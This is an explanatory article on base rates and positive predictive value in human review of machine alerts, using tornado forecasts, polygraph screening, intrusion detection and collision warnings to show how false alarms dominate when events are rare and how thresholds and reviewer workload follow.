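# Base rates and positive predictive value in human review of machine alerts

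## Alerts, base rates and predictive value

The positive predictive value (PPV) of an alert system is the share of its alerts that turn out to be real. It depends on how good the system is and on the base rate, or prevalence, which is the share of all monitored items that are the event the system is meant to detect. When that event is very rare, most alerts are false, even if the system's error rate is low by ordinary standards. This problem arises wherever people review what a machine flags, such as possible explosives in air cargo, break-ins on computer networks, or hospital drug orders that might harm the patient.

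### How the detector and the reviewer divide the work

Cazares (2015), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, illustrates human review of machine alerts with an imaginary cargo scanner. Boxes pass through the scanner one at a time. Trained staff examine by hand any box that sets off the alarm, and the rest go straight onto the aeroplane. The staff therefore cannot find a bomb in a box the scanner did not flag, however careful they are.

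A detector usually gives each item a score that rises the more the item resembles the event, and it alerts when the score passes a threshold. Whoever chooses the threshold faces a tradeoff, because a lower one catches more real events but also flags more harmless items. The tradeoff is less severe when the scores of real events and harmless items are further apart, a separation called discriminability.

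### Four outcomes, four measures

Each item has one of four outcomes. A real event is a hit if it triggers an alert and a miss if it does not. A harmless item is a false alarm if it triggers an alert and a correct rejection if it does not.

Tornado forecasts from the 1880s show how these counts turn into measures. In 1884 Sergeant John Finley began to forecast, twice a day, whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 regions east of the Rocky Mountains. His forecasts can be scored in the same way as machine alerts. *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) reports 28 hits, 23 misses, 72 false alarms and 2,680 correct rejections in 2,803 forecasts. Tornadoes occurred in 51 cases, a base rate of 1.8%.

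| Measure | What it divides by what | Finley's forecasts | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Hits ÷ all real events | 28 ÷ 51 = 55% | Sensitivity, recall, probability of detection |
| False-positive rate | False alarms ÷ all harmless items | 72 ÷ 2,752 = 2.6% | False alarm rate, one minus specificity |
| PPV | Hits ÷ all alerts | 28 ÷ 100 = 28% | Precision, one minus the false alarm ratio |
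| Accuracy | Hits plus correct rejections ÷ all items | 2,708 ÷ 2,803 = 96.6% | Fraction correct |

The 72 false alarms were 2.6% of the 2,752 cases without a tornado, which is the false-positive rate, but 72% of the 100 tornado forecasts. A buyer told that a detector has "a 3% false alarm rate" could easily picture three false alerts in every hundred, when the true number might be 72.

Specialists also confuse these two terms. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) wrote that the national "false alarm rate" for US tornado warnings in 2003 was 0.76, by which they meant the share of warnings that were false. They corrected the term in a *Corrigendum* (2009), which also surveyed 26 articles in American Meteorological Society journals and found that 10 used the two terms in ways that didn't match the accepted definitions. Cazares reports similarly loose usage in defence and homeland security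 documents. It helps to check the denominator of any quoted false alarm figure.

The false-positive rate also depends on what counts as one item. Cargo comes in boxes, but a lot of monitored material is continuous. Cazares gives the example of a vehicle that scans a road for buried bombs. Its false alarms are easy to count, but the number of correct rejections, or places where it rightly stayed silent, depends on whether the road is divided into stretches of ten metres or one centimetre. Shorter stretches give a lower false-positive rate, even though the vehicle stops for nothing just as often. For such systems, she recommends counting false alarms per hour or per metre. PPV doesn't have this problem as long as each alert is one unit of work for the reviewer, because its calculation doesn't use correct rejections.

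### A worked example

Suppose a detector with a hit rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1% monitors 10,000 items, of which 10 are real events. On average, it will flag 9.9 of the real events and 1% of the 9,990 harmless items, which is about 100. The reviewer therefore gets about 110 alerts, of which about 10 are real, so the PPV is about 9%.

If the same detector instead screens a stream in which 1,000 of the 10,000 items are real events, it flags 990 of them and 90 of the 9,000 harmless items. The PPV is then 990 out of 1,080, or about 92%.

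| | 10 real events in 10,000 | 1,000 real events in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.1% | 10% |
| Hits | about 10 | 990 |
| False alarms | about 100 | 90 |
| Misses | about 0 | 10 |
| Correct rejections | about 9,890 | 8,910 |
| PPV | about 9% | about 92% |

Both columns describe the same detector, and the number of false alarms is similar, at about 100 in the first and 90 in the second. The main difference is the number of real events. With 10 real events, even a perfect hit rate would produce only 10 true alerts alongside the 100 or so false ones.

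For any base rate, the formula is:

PPV = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [hit rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the share of all items that are hits. The denominator adds the share that are false alarms, so it covers every alert. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Statistics Notes*, give the same formula for medical tests, along with a version in odds that is easier to do in one's head. The odds version multiplies the odds that an item is real before any alert by the likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false-positive rate. For the detector above, the likelihood ratio is 99. In the stream with 10 real events, the odds start at 1 to 999, and an alert raises them to 99 to 999, or roughly 1 to 10. In the stream with 1,000 real events, they start at 1 to 9 and rise to 11 to 1. The alert is equally strong evidence in both streams, but the starting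 odds are much lower when events are rare.

A PPV measured in one setting therefore can't be assumed to hold in another. Altman and Bland illustrate this with a study of liver scans in which 75% of the patients had abnormal livers and 88% of the abnormal scans were correct. In a clinic where only 25% of patients had abnormal livers, the same scan would have a PPV of 45%. The difference can be larger for security equipment, because a test needs a decent number of real threats to measure the hit rate. If a laboratory tried the 99% detector on a batch in which half the items were real threats, 99% of its alerts would be correct. In the stream with 10 events in 10,000, about 9% would be. Cazares treats this as a difference of viewpoint between developers, who look at the hit rate and the false-positive rate, and the people who operate the system, who are affected by the PPV. Her imaginary scanner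 has a hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, which might please a developer, but at a base rate of about 1% it produces 90 true alarms and 500 false ones, so only 15% of its alarms are real.

A detector with a PPV of 9% is still useful. Someone inspecting items at random from the first stream would have to open about 1,000 to find one real event, while a reviewer using the detector would have to open about 11 alerts. This reduction is the whole reason to have a detector, and it is a good reason as long as the reviewer actually opens the alerts.

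When the detector raises no alert, however, it is nearly always correct. In the first stream, about 9,890 items produce no alert, and an average of only 0.1 of them are real events. But this is mostly because real events are rare, so it is little evidence that the detector is good. Someone who declared every item in that stream harmless without looking would be right 99.9% of the time.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

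Accuracy is also a misleading measure when real events are rare. The detector in the first stream classifies about 9,900 of the 10,000 items correctly, so it is 99% accurate. A detector that never alerts would miss all 10 real events but still be 99.9% accurate, because it would classify the 9,990 harmless items correctly.

Finley faced this objection in the year he started. He claimed that 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. According to Stephenson, a critic named Gilbert replied that Finley could have scored 98.2% by forecasting no tornado every time. Gilbert was right that accuracy was a poor measure, but Stephenson's own analysis finds that the forecasts had real skill. Accuracy gives each item equal weight, so when nearly all items are harmless, it almost entirely measures how the detector treats harmless items.

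The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie detector tests for the US government, calculates what would happen if a polygraph screened 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. It assumes a more accurate polygraph than the research supports. With the threshold set to catch most of the spies, 1,606 people fail, 8 of them spies. With a much stricter threshold, only 41 people fail, and the test classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly. But only 2 of those 41 are spies, and the other 8 spies pass.

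The strict threshold is far more accurate than the lenient one, which gets only 84% of employees right, but it catches far fewer spies. Its PPV is higher (about 5% against 0.5%), yet 39 of the 41 people who fail are loyal. The better choice depends on the consequences of investigating a loyal employee and of leaving a spy in place, which no single percentage measures. The committee concluded that neither choice was acceptable for screening staff at the Department of Energy. It advised that any agencies that did use the polygraph should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, and never as grounds for action against the employee.

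The meaning of "accurate" also varies between fields. In *Lecture 73*, slides from a university course on computer security, Young calls an intrusion detector accurate if it detects all genuine attacks. That is a hit rate of 100%, which a detector could achieve by flagging everything.

### Two ways for a reviewer to go wrong

Base-rate neglect means judging how likely an event is from the evidence at hand while giving too little weight to how rare it is. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), gives a medical example. A patient tests positive for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, and the test is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The chance that the patient has the disease is about 1%, though many people would put it near 99%. Axelsson was surprised by the answer himself, and psychologists have run experiments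 on how people handle such problems.

Alert fatigue is a decline in response to alerts after exposure to many of them, most of them false or unimportant. Much of the writing on it comes from medicine, where software warns doctors about allergies and drug interactions as they prescribe, and definitions there differ slightly. The review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* repeats a definition based on behaviour, "declining physician responsiveness to a particular type of alert" with repeated exposure. *On the alert*, a report on a European workshop, describes a mental state that sets in when alerts take up too much time and mental energy. The difference matters when measuring fatigue, because a computer log records what doctors did with an alert, not their mental state.

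Reviewers may dismiss alerts for reasons other than fatigue. Hospital researchers call a dismissal an override, and *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified clinical decision. In the worked example, a tireless reviewer who investigated all 110 alerts and judged each one correctly would still dismiss 100 of them. When PPV is low, we should expect good reviewers to have a high override rate. The problem is the real events dismissed along with the false alarms, and the override rate alone does not show how many there are.

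Base-rate neglect and alert fatigue cause opposite errors. When an alert has a 9% chance of being real, a person who neglects the base rate may treat it as almost certain, while a fatigued person may dismiss it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that security staff who ignore the low base rate act on every signal, most of them false, while staff who ignore the signals make the detector useless. One person could make both errors, trusting the first alert of the job too much and the five-hundredth too little. Correcting one error could also worsen the other, since a reviewer who learns that nine in ten alerts are false understands the odds better but also has an excuse to stop looking.

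Axelsson believed that a low PPV would quickly teach a security officer to ignore all alarms, even when there were few enough to investigate every one. He acknowledged that nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, and relied instead on research from power stations and other industrial plants. The formula for PPV gives the mix of true and false alerts that will reach a reviewer, but it doesn't predict how the reviewer will respond. Several kinds of evidence bear on that question. Theoretical work covers how few false positives are tolerable when events are rare, and how many hours of review a detector's errors will take. Controlled experiments have examined how people judge a single alert, how they respond to a long run of unreliable ones, and how well they search for targets that seldom appear. Evidence from outside the laboratory includes alert records from hospitals and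 from security and fraud teams, case reports of alerts that staff dismissed or switched off, and tests of ways to reduce the number of false alerts that people must review.

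## How low the false-positive rate must be when events are rare

Someone who buys or designs a detector often needs to run the PPV calculation backwards. They know roughly how rare the event is and what share of the alerts ought to be real, and they want to know how many false positives that leaves room for. The odds form of the formula is the easiest place to start:

odds that an alert is real = base-rate odds × (hit rate ÷ false-positive rate)

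Odds are a probability divided by its complement, so a PPV of 50% means odds of 1 and a PPV of 90% means odds of 9. Solving for the false-positive rate gives a ceiling:

highest false-positive rate = hit rate × [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV]

Suppose 1 item in 10,000 is a real event, the detector catches 90% of them, and the reviewer wants half of the alerts to be real. The false-positive rate can then be at most 0.9 × (1 ÷ 9,999) × 1, or about 9 in 100,000. Counting gives the same answer. A million items contain 100 real events, of which the detector catches 90, so it can raise at most 90 false alarms among the 999,900 harmless items. That limit rises to 810 false alarms if the reviewer accepts one real alert in ten, and falls to 10 if nine in ten must be real.

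Starting from this detector, it makes a great difference which of its two rates an engineer improves.

| Detector | Hit rate | False-positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90% | 9 in 100,000 | 50% |
| Catches every real event | 100% | 9 in 100,000 | 53% |
| Raises a tenth of the false alarms | 90% | 9 in 1,000,000 | 91% |

The odds that an alert is real depend on the ratio of the hit rate to the false-positive rate. Raising a 90% hit rate to 100% multiplies those odds by only 1.11, but the false-positive rate has no such limit and could in principle fall a thousandfold. A detector with a poor hit rate has more to gain, since going from 10% to 90% would multiply the odds by nine. The hit rate also matters apart from these odds, because reviewers never see the events that the detector misses.

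Psychologists made a version of this argument long before computer security researchers did. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) held that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than a clinician could make from the base rates alone. They complained that published work on tests almost never gave the base rates, so readers could not check whether a test met this standard. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they had also noticed that colleagues tended to treat a sign's hit rate as its PPV.

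For a rare event, a detector classifies more items correctly than a policy of never alerting only if its PPV is above 50%. The detector differs from that policy only on the items it flags. Each hit adds one correct classification and each false alarm removes one, so hits must outnumber false alarms. Finley's tornado forecasts failed this standard but still had skill, so a detector that fails it can also be well worth having.

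### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to software that detects computer break-ins. He expanded the argument in the 2000 journal version. He imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. It logs about 1,000,000 records of activity a day, and one security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms.

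He assumed two attempted intrusions a day and estimated that each affects about ten records, based on an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in system logs. Intrusions therefore affect 20 of the day's million records, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. He then treated every ten records as one "event", so the detector judges 100,000 events a day, two of which are attacks.

Axelsson plotted the PPV, which he called the Bayesian detection rate, against the false-positive rate. The table below follows from his assumptions.

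| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | PPV at a hit rate of 100% | PPV at a hit rate of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.14% |

Losing 30% of the hits lowers PPV much less than a tenfold rise in false positives does. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit an intrusion detector. He advised measuring false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect, not against the huge number of harmless events. For his installation he asked for a hit rate of 70% with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. He expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would write more log records and attacks were unlikely to multiply at the same pace.

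Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests of real detectors, using the value most favorable to the detector where a study gave a range. Some were anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual for a user or machine. Others were signature detectors, which look for patterns defined in advance as signs of an attack. Two anomaly detectors from a 1993 study by Helman and Liepins had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Across all the tests, several systems missed the requirement by a factor of 10 to 1,000, which Axelsson translated into a PPV between 15% and 0.15%. But the best signature detector in an evaluation for DARPA, the US military research agency, came close to meeting it, as did two methods that Warrender and colleagues had tried on system activity recorded mostly from computers in everyday use.

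Axelsson was therefore less pessimistic in the journal version than in the 1999 paper. In the earlier paper, he had doubted that even detectors with predefined rules, which people thought least prone to false alarms, could reach a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 while catching at least half of the attacks. He was still wary of the good results. When the DARPA testers used attacks that were new to the detectors, hit rates fell sharply. False-positive rates didn't rise, but he suspected that this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless background traffic. US export restrictions kept him from checking the data. He concluded that proving detectors couldn't meet his standard would take as much work as proving they could.

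Reports from working systems of the time fit Axelsson's range. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites studies from 2000 and 2003 for the claim that typically more than 90% of alarms are false, and often as many as 99%. In Axelsson's table, those percentages correspond to false-positive rates of roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The match is loose because the systems in those reports may have had a different base rate from the one he assumed.

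### What counts as one item

The false-positive limit of 1 in 100,000 depends largely on the decision to count blocks of ten log records. If we count users at the same installation instead, and 2 of the 24 are attackers on a given day, the base rate is 8%. With a hit rate of 70%, the limit for a PPV of 50% is then about 6 in 100, which is thousands of times higher.

Changing the unit doesn't make the detector's task any easier. The detector catches an average of 1.4 attacks a day, and a PPV of at least 50% requires that false alarms not exceed hits, so the limit is 1.4 false alarms a day. This limit is the same with either unit because it is stated as false alarms per day, the kind of count Cazares recommends.

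Measuring PPV over larger units, such as users instead of events, can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a detector has a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 per event, and its 100 or so daily false alarms occur at random. Each user generates about 4,000 events a day, so about 98% of the harmless users will set off at least one alarm. A list of flagged users would have a PPV of 8%, compared with 2% for single events. But nearly everyone would be on the list, so the officer could do as well by picking a user at random.

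Axelsson admitted that he had "somewhat skirted the issue" of units, and thought different kinds of attack called for different units. For example, someone using a stolen account might leave traces in far more than ten records.

In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) estimated how many analysts a network would need to review its false positives, counting by packets, the small pieces in which data travel across a network. He started from a network that received 2.5 terabytes a day in 2011, or roughly 120 million packets an hour at about 871 bytes each. He assumed that a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them, which gives about 442,700 false positives an hour. If each analyst can examine 12 alerts an hour, about 36,900 analysts must be on duty at once, or about 147,600 across four shifts. Erbacher presents the headcount as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

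Even the order of magnitude depends on the assumption that every flagged packet needs its own five minutes of review. Alerts tend to come in clusters. If 1,000 flagged packets typically came from one harmless connection or one badly configured machine, and an analyst could settle them all with one decision, the same detector would need about 37 analysts per shift. Erbacher grants that counting whole sessions is "less problematic" than counting packets. He also reports the argument that analysts can dismiss most false positives at a glance, but objects that nobody has validated it. He replies that researchers should study false positives as closely as hits, and I know of no better reply.

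Erbacher gives little evidence on duplication, but what he gives suggests a more modest saving. He quotes a survey by the security company FireEye in which executives at large firms classed 64% of their alerts as redundant. Removing those would cut the work by a factor of about three. However, these alerts had already reached a security team, and software may have merged many others before that point.

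### Waiting for more than one alert

Clustering can also help to find an attacker who stays on a system, because the detector has several chances to flag them. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 is a hacker, and each day the detector flags 90% of hackers and 1% of normal users. One alert multiplies the odds that a user is a hacker by 90, which raises the probability to only 0.9%. If the errors on different days are independent, an alert on a second day raises it to 45% and a third to nearly 99%.

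Independence is a strong assumption. A normal user whose job involves odd-looking commands will probably trigger the same rule tomorrow, and then the second alert adds almost no evidence. Waiting for a second alert also gives a real hacker more time.

Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008) studied this tradeoff in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*. Taking the user as the unit of analysis, they modelled mathematically how long a firm should wait before it acts on a signal. Many firms would find the optimal waiting time difficult to put into practice, so they also derived a simpler "myopic" policy. A related paper, *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008), explains that, in choosing detector settings, a myopic policy minimises the expected cost in the current period, whereas an optimal one also considers future periods.

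In simulations, the myopic waiting policy behaved much like the optimal one. It also did better than rules that *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes as common in practice, including "m-strike" policies, which act after a fixed number of signals. The policy improves decisions without improving the detector, which counters the claim that a low base rate makes a detector useless. This applies to attackers who can be watched for a while, whereas Axelsson mostly had in mind immediate attacks, which provide no such history. The evidence is also simulated, so it depends on the model's assumptions about how hackers and normal users behave.

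### Unknown base rates and unrealistic tests

Axelsson called his probabilities subjective because figures on real attempted intrusions were hard to get. The highest tolerable false-positive rate is almost proportional to the base rate, so if his installation faced 20 attacks a day instead of 2, it could tolerate about ten times as many false positives. A detector with a hit rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would then have a PPV of 58% instead of 12%. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100, the PPV would rise only from 0.14% to 1.4%. His conclusion is therefore safe for detectors that missed the requirement by a factor of a thousand, but much less so for those that came close.

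Attackers also have some control over these numbers. They choose how often to attack, and Axelsson expected the more skilful ones to vary their methods to get past known signatures. If that cut the hit rate from 70% to 10%, the PPV at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would drop from 58% to 17%. He also repeats old security lore, citing a 1948 source, that an intruder should tackle an electronic alarm during normal working hours, when false alarms have made the guards lax.

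Published tests do little to establish these figures. Erbacher points to a test set in which 40% of the items were attacks, so a PPV measured on it would be far higher than on a real network. The false-positive rate doesn't depend on the share of attacks, so a tester could in principle measure it on such a set and recompute the PPV for a realistic share. But measuring very low rates requires a great many harmless items. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 300,000 harmless items, so a test with that result only just supports the claim that the rate is no higher. The harmless items also have to resemble the ones the detector will process in use.

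Inconsistent definitions also make it harder to compare reported rates with the ceiling. Erbacher found papers on intrusion detection that computed the "false alarm rate" as the share of attacks missed. The 0.37% in his own calculation comes from a paper that gives different values for the false alarm rate and the false-positive rate, and he had to guess what "false-positive rate" meant there.

### Why half the alerts should be real

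The highest acceptable false-positive rate depends on the required PPV, which the formula does not determine. Axelsson thought a security officer would need at least half the alarms to be real. He called this estimate conservative because studies of industrial plants suggested to him that most operators would already have stopped trusting a device that was wrong half the time.

Checking alerts can be worth the cost even when the PPV is far below 50%. A check is worthwhile if the PPV times the loss prevented exceeds the cost of the check. Erbacher cites an average cost of $3.92 million for a successful attack. Suppose a five-minute check costs $5, and only one real alert in a thousand would have led to a loss of that size. Checking a real alert then prevents an average loss of about $3,900, so checking pays if at least about 1 alert in 800 is real, a PPV of little more than 0.1%. This assumes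 that reviewers recognise the attack and that there are enough of them to get through the queue.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), which describes a detector for malicious commands, takes a similar view. It reports far more false positives than the developers had expected, which they later attributed to the low base rate. They still advised against tuning the false positives away, because that would risk missing real attacks, and preferred to have analysts sift through the extra alerts. An analyst who clears 12 alerts an hour could review 100 false alarms a day in a little over eight hours. Reviewing Erbacher's 442,700 an hour would not be feasible unless grouping or further filtering first removed nearly all of them.

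Axelsson and these developers mainly disagree about how reviewers respond to frequent false alerts. If reviewers stay careful when 98 alerts in 100 are false, a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 is tolerable in his installation, and the requirement of 1 in 100,000 is a hundred times stricter than necessary. If they stop looking, the cost calculation fails because it counts losses as prevented when they are not. The base rate and the two error rates determine the PPV, but only observation can show what reviewers do at that PPV. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* notes that claims about this behavior in intrusion detection still lacked an empirical test more than twenty years after Axelsson's paper.

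## From discriminability to reviewer workload

A ceiling on the false-positive rate is only useful if a detector can stay under it and still catch most real events, since raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also reduces hits. Signal detection theory describes which pairs of hit and false-positive rates a given detector can reach. With those rates and the time each check takes, we can work out how many hours of review the detector will create.

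### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose a detector scores many harmless items and many real events. In the theory's simplest version, each group's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The two curves have the same width, but the curve for real events is centered on a higher score. Because the curves overlap, any threshold will leave some harmless items above it or some real events below it, and usually both. The hit rate is the share of real events that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that do.

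Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. It can be calculated from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.64 for 5%. Cazares's imagined cargo scanner, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, therefore has a d′ of about 2.9. *Magnitudes of dprimes for true positives and false positive rates*, a statistics page from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, notes that values above 2 are regarded as atypical. Axelsson's requirement for intrusion detectors, a hit rate of 70% with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, corresponds to a d′ of 4.8.

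Moving the threshold changes both rates but not d′. In the National Research Council's polygraph example, the formula gives a d′ of about 1.8 for both the lenient threshold (a hit rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 16%) and the strict one (20% and 0.4%).

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Swets describes the version drawn from empirical data, which doesn't require the scores to follow bell curves. Developers often summarise the graph by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen real event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. A useless detector has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1.

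### A million items a day

In this example, a detector screens a million items a day, 100 of which are real events. Its owner sets the threshold to catch 90 of them, and a reviewer spends five minutes on each alert. The table shows the workload for three values of d′, assuming that the scores of real events and of other items follow bell curves of equal width.

| d′ | AUC | False alerts per day | PPV | Review hours per day | Reviewers on eight-hour shifts |
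|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.983 | 42,900 | 0.2% | 3,580 | 447 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 3,280 | 2.7% | 281 | 35 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 100 | 47% | 16 | 2 |

Raising d′ from 3 to 4 cuts false alerts by a factor of 13, and raising it from 4 to 5 cuts them by a factor of 33. The factor grows because a bell curve thins out faster the further it gets from its centre. Modest technical improvements can therefore save reviewers a lot of time. For example, raising d′ from 4 to 4.5 would reduce review time from 281 hours a day to about 61.

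The AUC barely reflects any of this. Even an AUC as high as 0.983 means that, on average across all real events, 1.7% of harmless items score higher than the event does, or about 17,000 in a million. Real events with unusually low scores account for most of this, and the owner has to set a low threshold to catch them. The AUC also averages over the whole ROC curve, including thresholds that would flag half of all items, although only a thin strip at the curve's left edge is usable when events are this rare.

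Reviewers are unlikely to know either statistic. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, suggest that operators can learn from experience roughly what share of alarms is real, but not the hit rate or false-positive rate behind it. To a reviewer, the detector with a d′ of 3 is a machine that raises 477 false alerts for every real one.

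### When the scores don't follow bell curves

The table depends on the far tail of the distribution of harmless scores. At a d′ of 5, the threshold lies 3.7 standard deviations above the harmless average, and the model predicts that only 1 harmless item in 10,000 will exceed it. A developer who estimates d′ from a few hundred items and uses it to predict a rate of 1 in 10,000 is relying almost entirely on the assumed shape of that distribution.

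Harmless items often include some that look a lot like the event. Suppose 1 harmless item in 1,000 is of this kind, such as a box of electronics with batteries and loose wires, and the detector flags half of them. This adds 500 false alerts a day. For the detector with a d′ of 3, that is a small addition to the 42,900 it already raises. For the detector with a d′ of 5, it increases false alerts from 100 to 600, lowers PPV from 47% to 13% and increases the review work from 16 hours a day to about 58.

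The two curves may also have different widths. Real events' scores can vary more than harmless ones, particularly if the events include several kinds of attack. Suppose the centres are still five standard deviations of the harmless scores apart, but the real events' scores have twice the standard deviation. Catching 90 of the 100 real events then requires a much lower threshold, which raises false alerts from 100 a day to about 7,400. The measured d′ also changes with the threshold, so a single value no longer describes the detector.

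The most useful figure for a buyer is the number of alerts the detector raises on a few weeks of their own traffic at the threshold they plan to use. Real events are rare enough that nearly all of those alerts will be false, so the count is a fair estimate of the workload even before anyone sorts them. The count is little help in estimating the hit rate, which still requires a test with real or simulated events.

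### Collision warnings

Systems that warn drivers of an impending crash have a particularly low base rate. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) used an analytical model to show that even a sensitive alarm can therefore have a low posterior probability of a collision, or PPV. They also noted that drivers dislike false warnings.

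The equal-variance model shows how much each factor contributes. The table gives the PPV for three base rates, with the threshold set to catch either 90% or 50% of real events.

| d′ | Hit rate | Base rate 1 in 100 | Base rate 1 in 10,000 | Base rate 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 17% | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 3 | 50% | 79% | 3.6% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 90% | 73% | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 50% | 99% | 61% | 1.6% |
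| 5 | 90% | 99% | 47% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 50% | above 99.9% | 99% | 64% |

A stricter threshold can raise PPV a lot, but here it misses 40 of every 100 real events. When the base rate is one in a million, PPV stays below 1% even with a d′ of 5, unless the owner accepts that many misses.

Road data suggest that the base rate for collisions is at the low end of this range or below it. Smith and Zhang (2004), in *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 9)*, cite an estimate that a given driver has a rear-end collision about once every 25 years. They also report preliminary data from a field test in which the first 15 drivers received about 4 alerts per 100 miles, or 1.5 an hour. At that rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would get 400 alerts annually, or 10,000 over the 25 years between collisions.

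That ratio is rough. Smith and Zhang cite another estimate, which counts only police-reported crashes in which the vehicle hits the one in front. It implies about one collision in 128 years of driving, or around 51,000 alerts per collision. Near misses also deserve a warning, and they are more common than crashes. Even allowing for these, Smith and Zhang expect unneeded alerts to outnumber appropriate ones by several orders of magnitude if the unneeded ones occur more than once an hour. Drivers in the field test tended to call the system unreliable. Drivers in earlier, shorter pilot trials had received alerts more often but minded them less, and Smith and Zhang suggest this may be because the novelty hadn't worn off. An engineering guideline they cite recommends less than one nuisance alert a week.

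For a collision warning, the threshold also determines how early the driver is alerted. *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* (Jones, 2007) describes the tradeoff. An early alert leaves more time to brake or steer but is more likely to be unnecessary, because the hazard may clear by itself. Predictions further ahead are also less certain, so an early warning has a lower d′ than a late one from the same sensors. Delaying alerts until a crash was nearly certain would make them more accurate, but it might then be too late for the driver to act.

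Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, call the human consequence disuse, meaning that people neglect or switch off automation that could have helped them. They attribute much of it to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore the base rate when they trade false alarms against misses. A designer who accounts for the base rate still has to decide how many false alarms to accept, which depends on how serious a false alarm is compared with a miss.

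### The threshold that costs the least

The break-even calculation for checking an alert also gives the best threshold. Suppose a review costs $20, a missed event costs $100,000, and the reviewer always recognises a real event. Reviewing an item is then worth the cost if its chance of being real is above 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. The best threshold is the score at which an item has this chance of being real.

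To find that score, we need the likelihood ratio at a single point, which is the height of the real-event curve there divided by the height of the harmless curve. Multiplying this ratio by the base-rate odds gives the odds that an item with that score is real. The threshold that costs the least is the score at which

likelihood ratio = [(1 − base rate) ÷ base rate] × [review cost ÷ (miss cost − review cost)]

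With 100 real events in a million items, the minimum likelihood ratio for an alert is 9,999 × (20 ÷ 99,980), or about 2. The detector should alert on any item whose score is at least twice as likely among real events as among harmless items. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the threshold is d′ ÷ 2 + ln(minimum likelihood ratio) ÷ d′ standard deviations above the average harmless score.

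For a d′ of 3, that comes to 1.73 standard deviations. The detector then catches 90% of events and raises about 41,700 false alerts a day, which nearly matches the first row of the workload table. That setting is therefore close to the best available, even though its PPV is only 0.2%. The reviews cost about $836,000 a day and prevent about $9 million in losses.

The owner should also run a better detector at a lower PPV than one might expect. With a d′ of 5, a threshold that catches 90 of the 100 events has a PPV of 47%. The best threshold catches 99 but raises about 4,260 alerts in total, so its PPV is 2.3%. The additional 4,070 reviews cost about $81,000 and prevent nine more losses, worth $900,000.

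The PPV of all alerts together can be misleading here, because it averages strong alerts with weak ones. The weakest alerts have only a 0.02% chance of being real, which is the break-even point, so reviewing anything weaker would cost more than it saves. An owner who compared only the overall PPV of 2.3% with the break-even point could wrongly conclude that the threshold should be lower.

The best threshold also changes with the base rate. If there were 10 real events a day instead of 100, the required likelihood ratio would rise to 20. The detector with a d′ of 3 should then catch only 69% of events, with about 6,200 false alerts, because catching the rest would cost more than the losses it would prevent.

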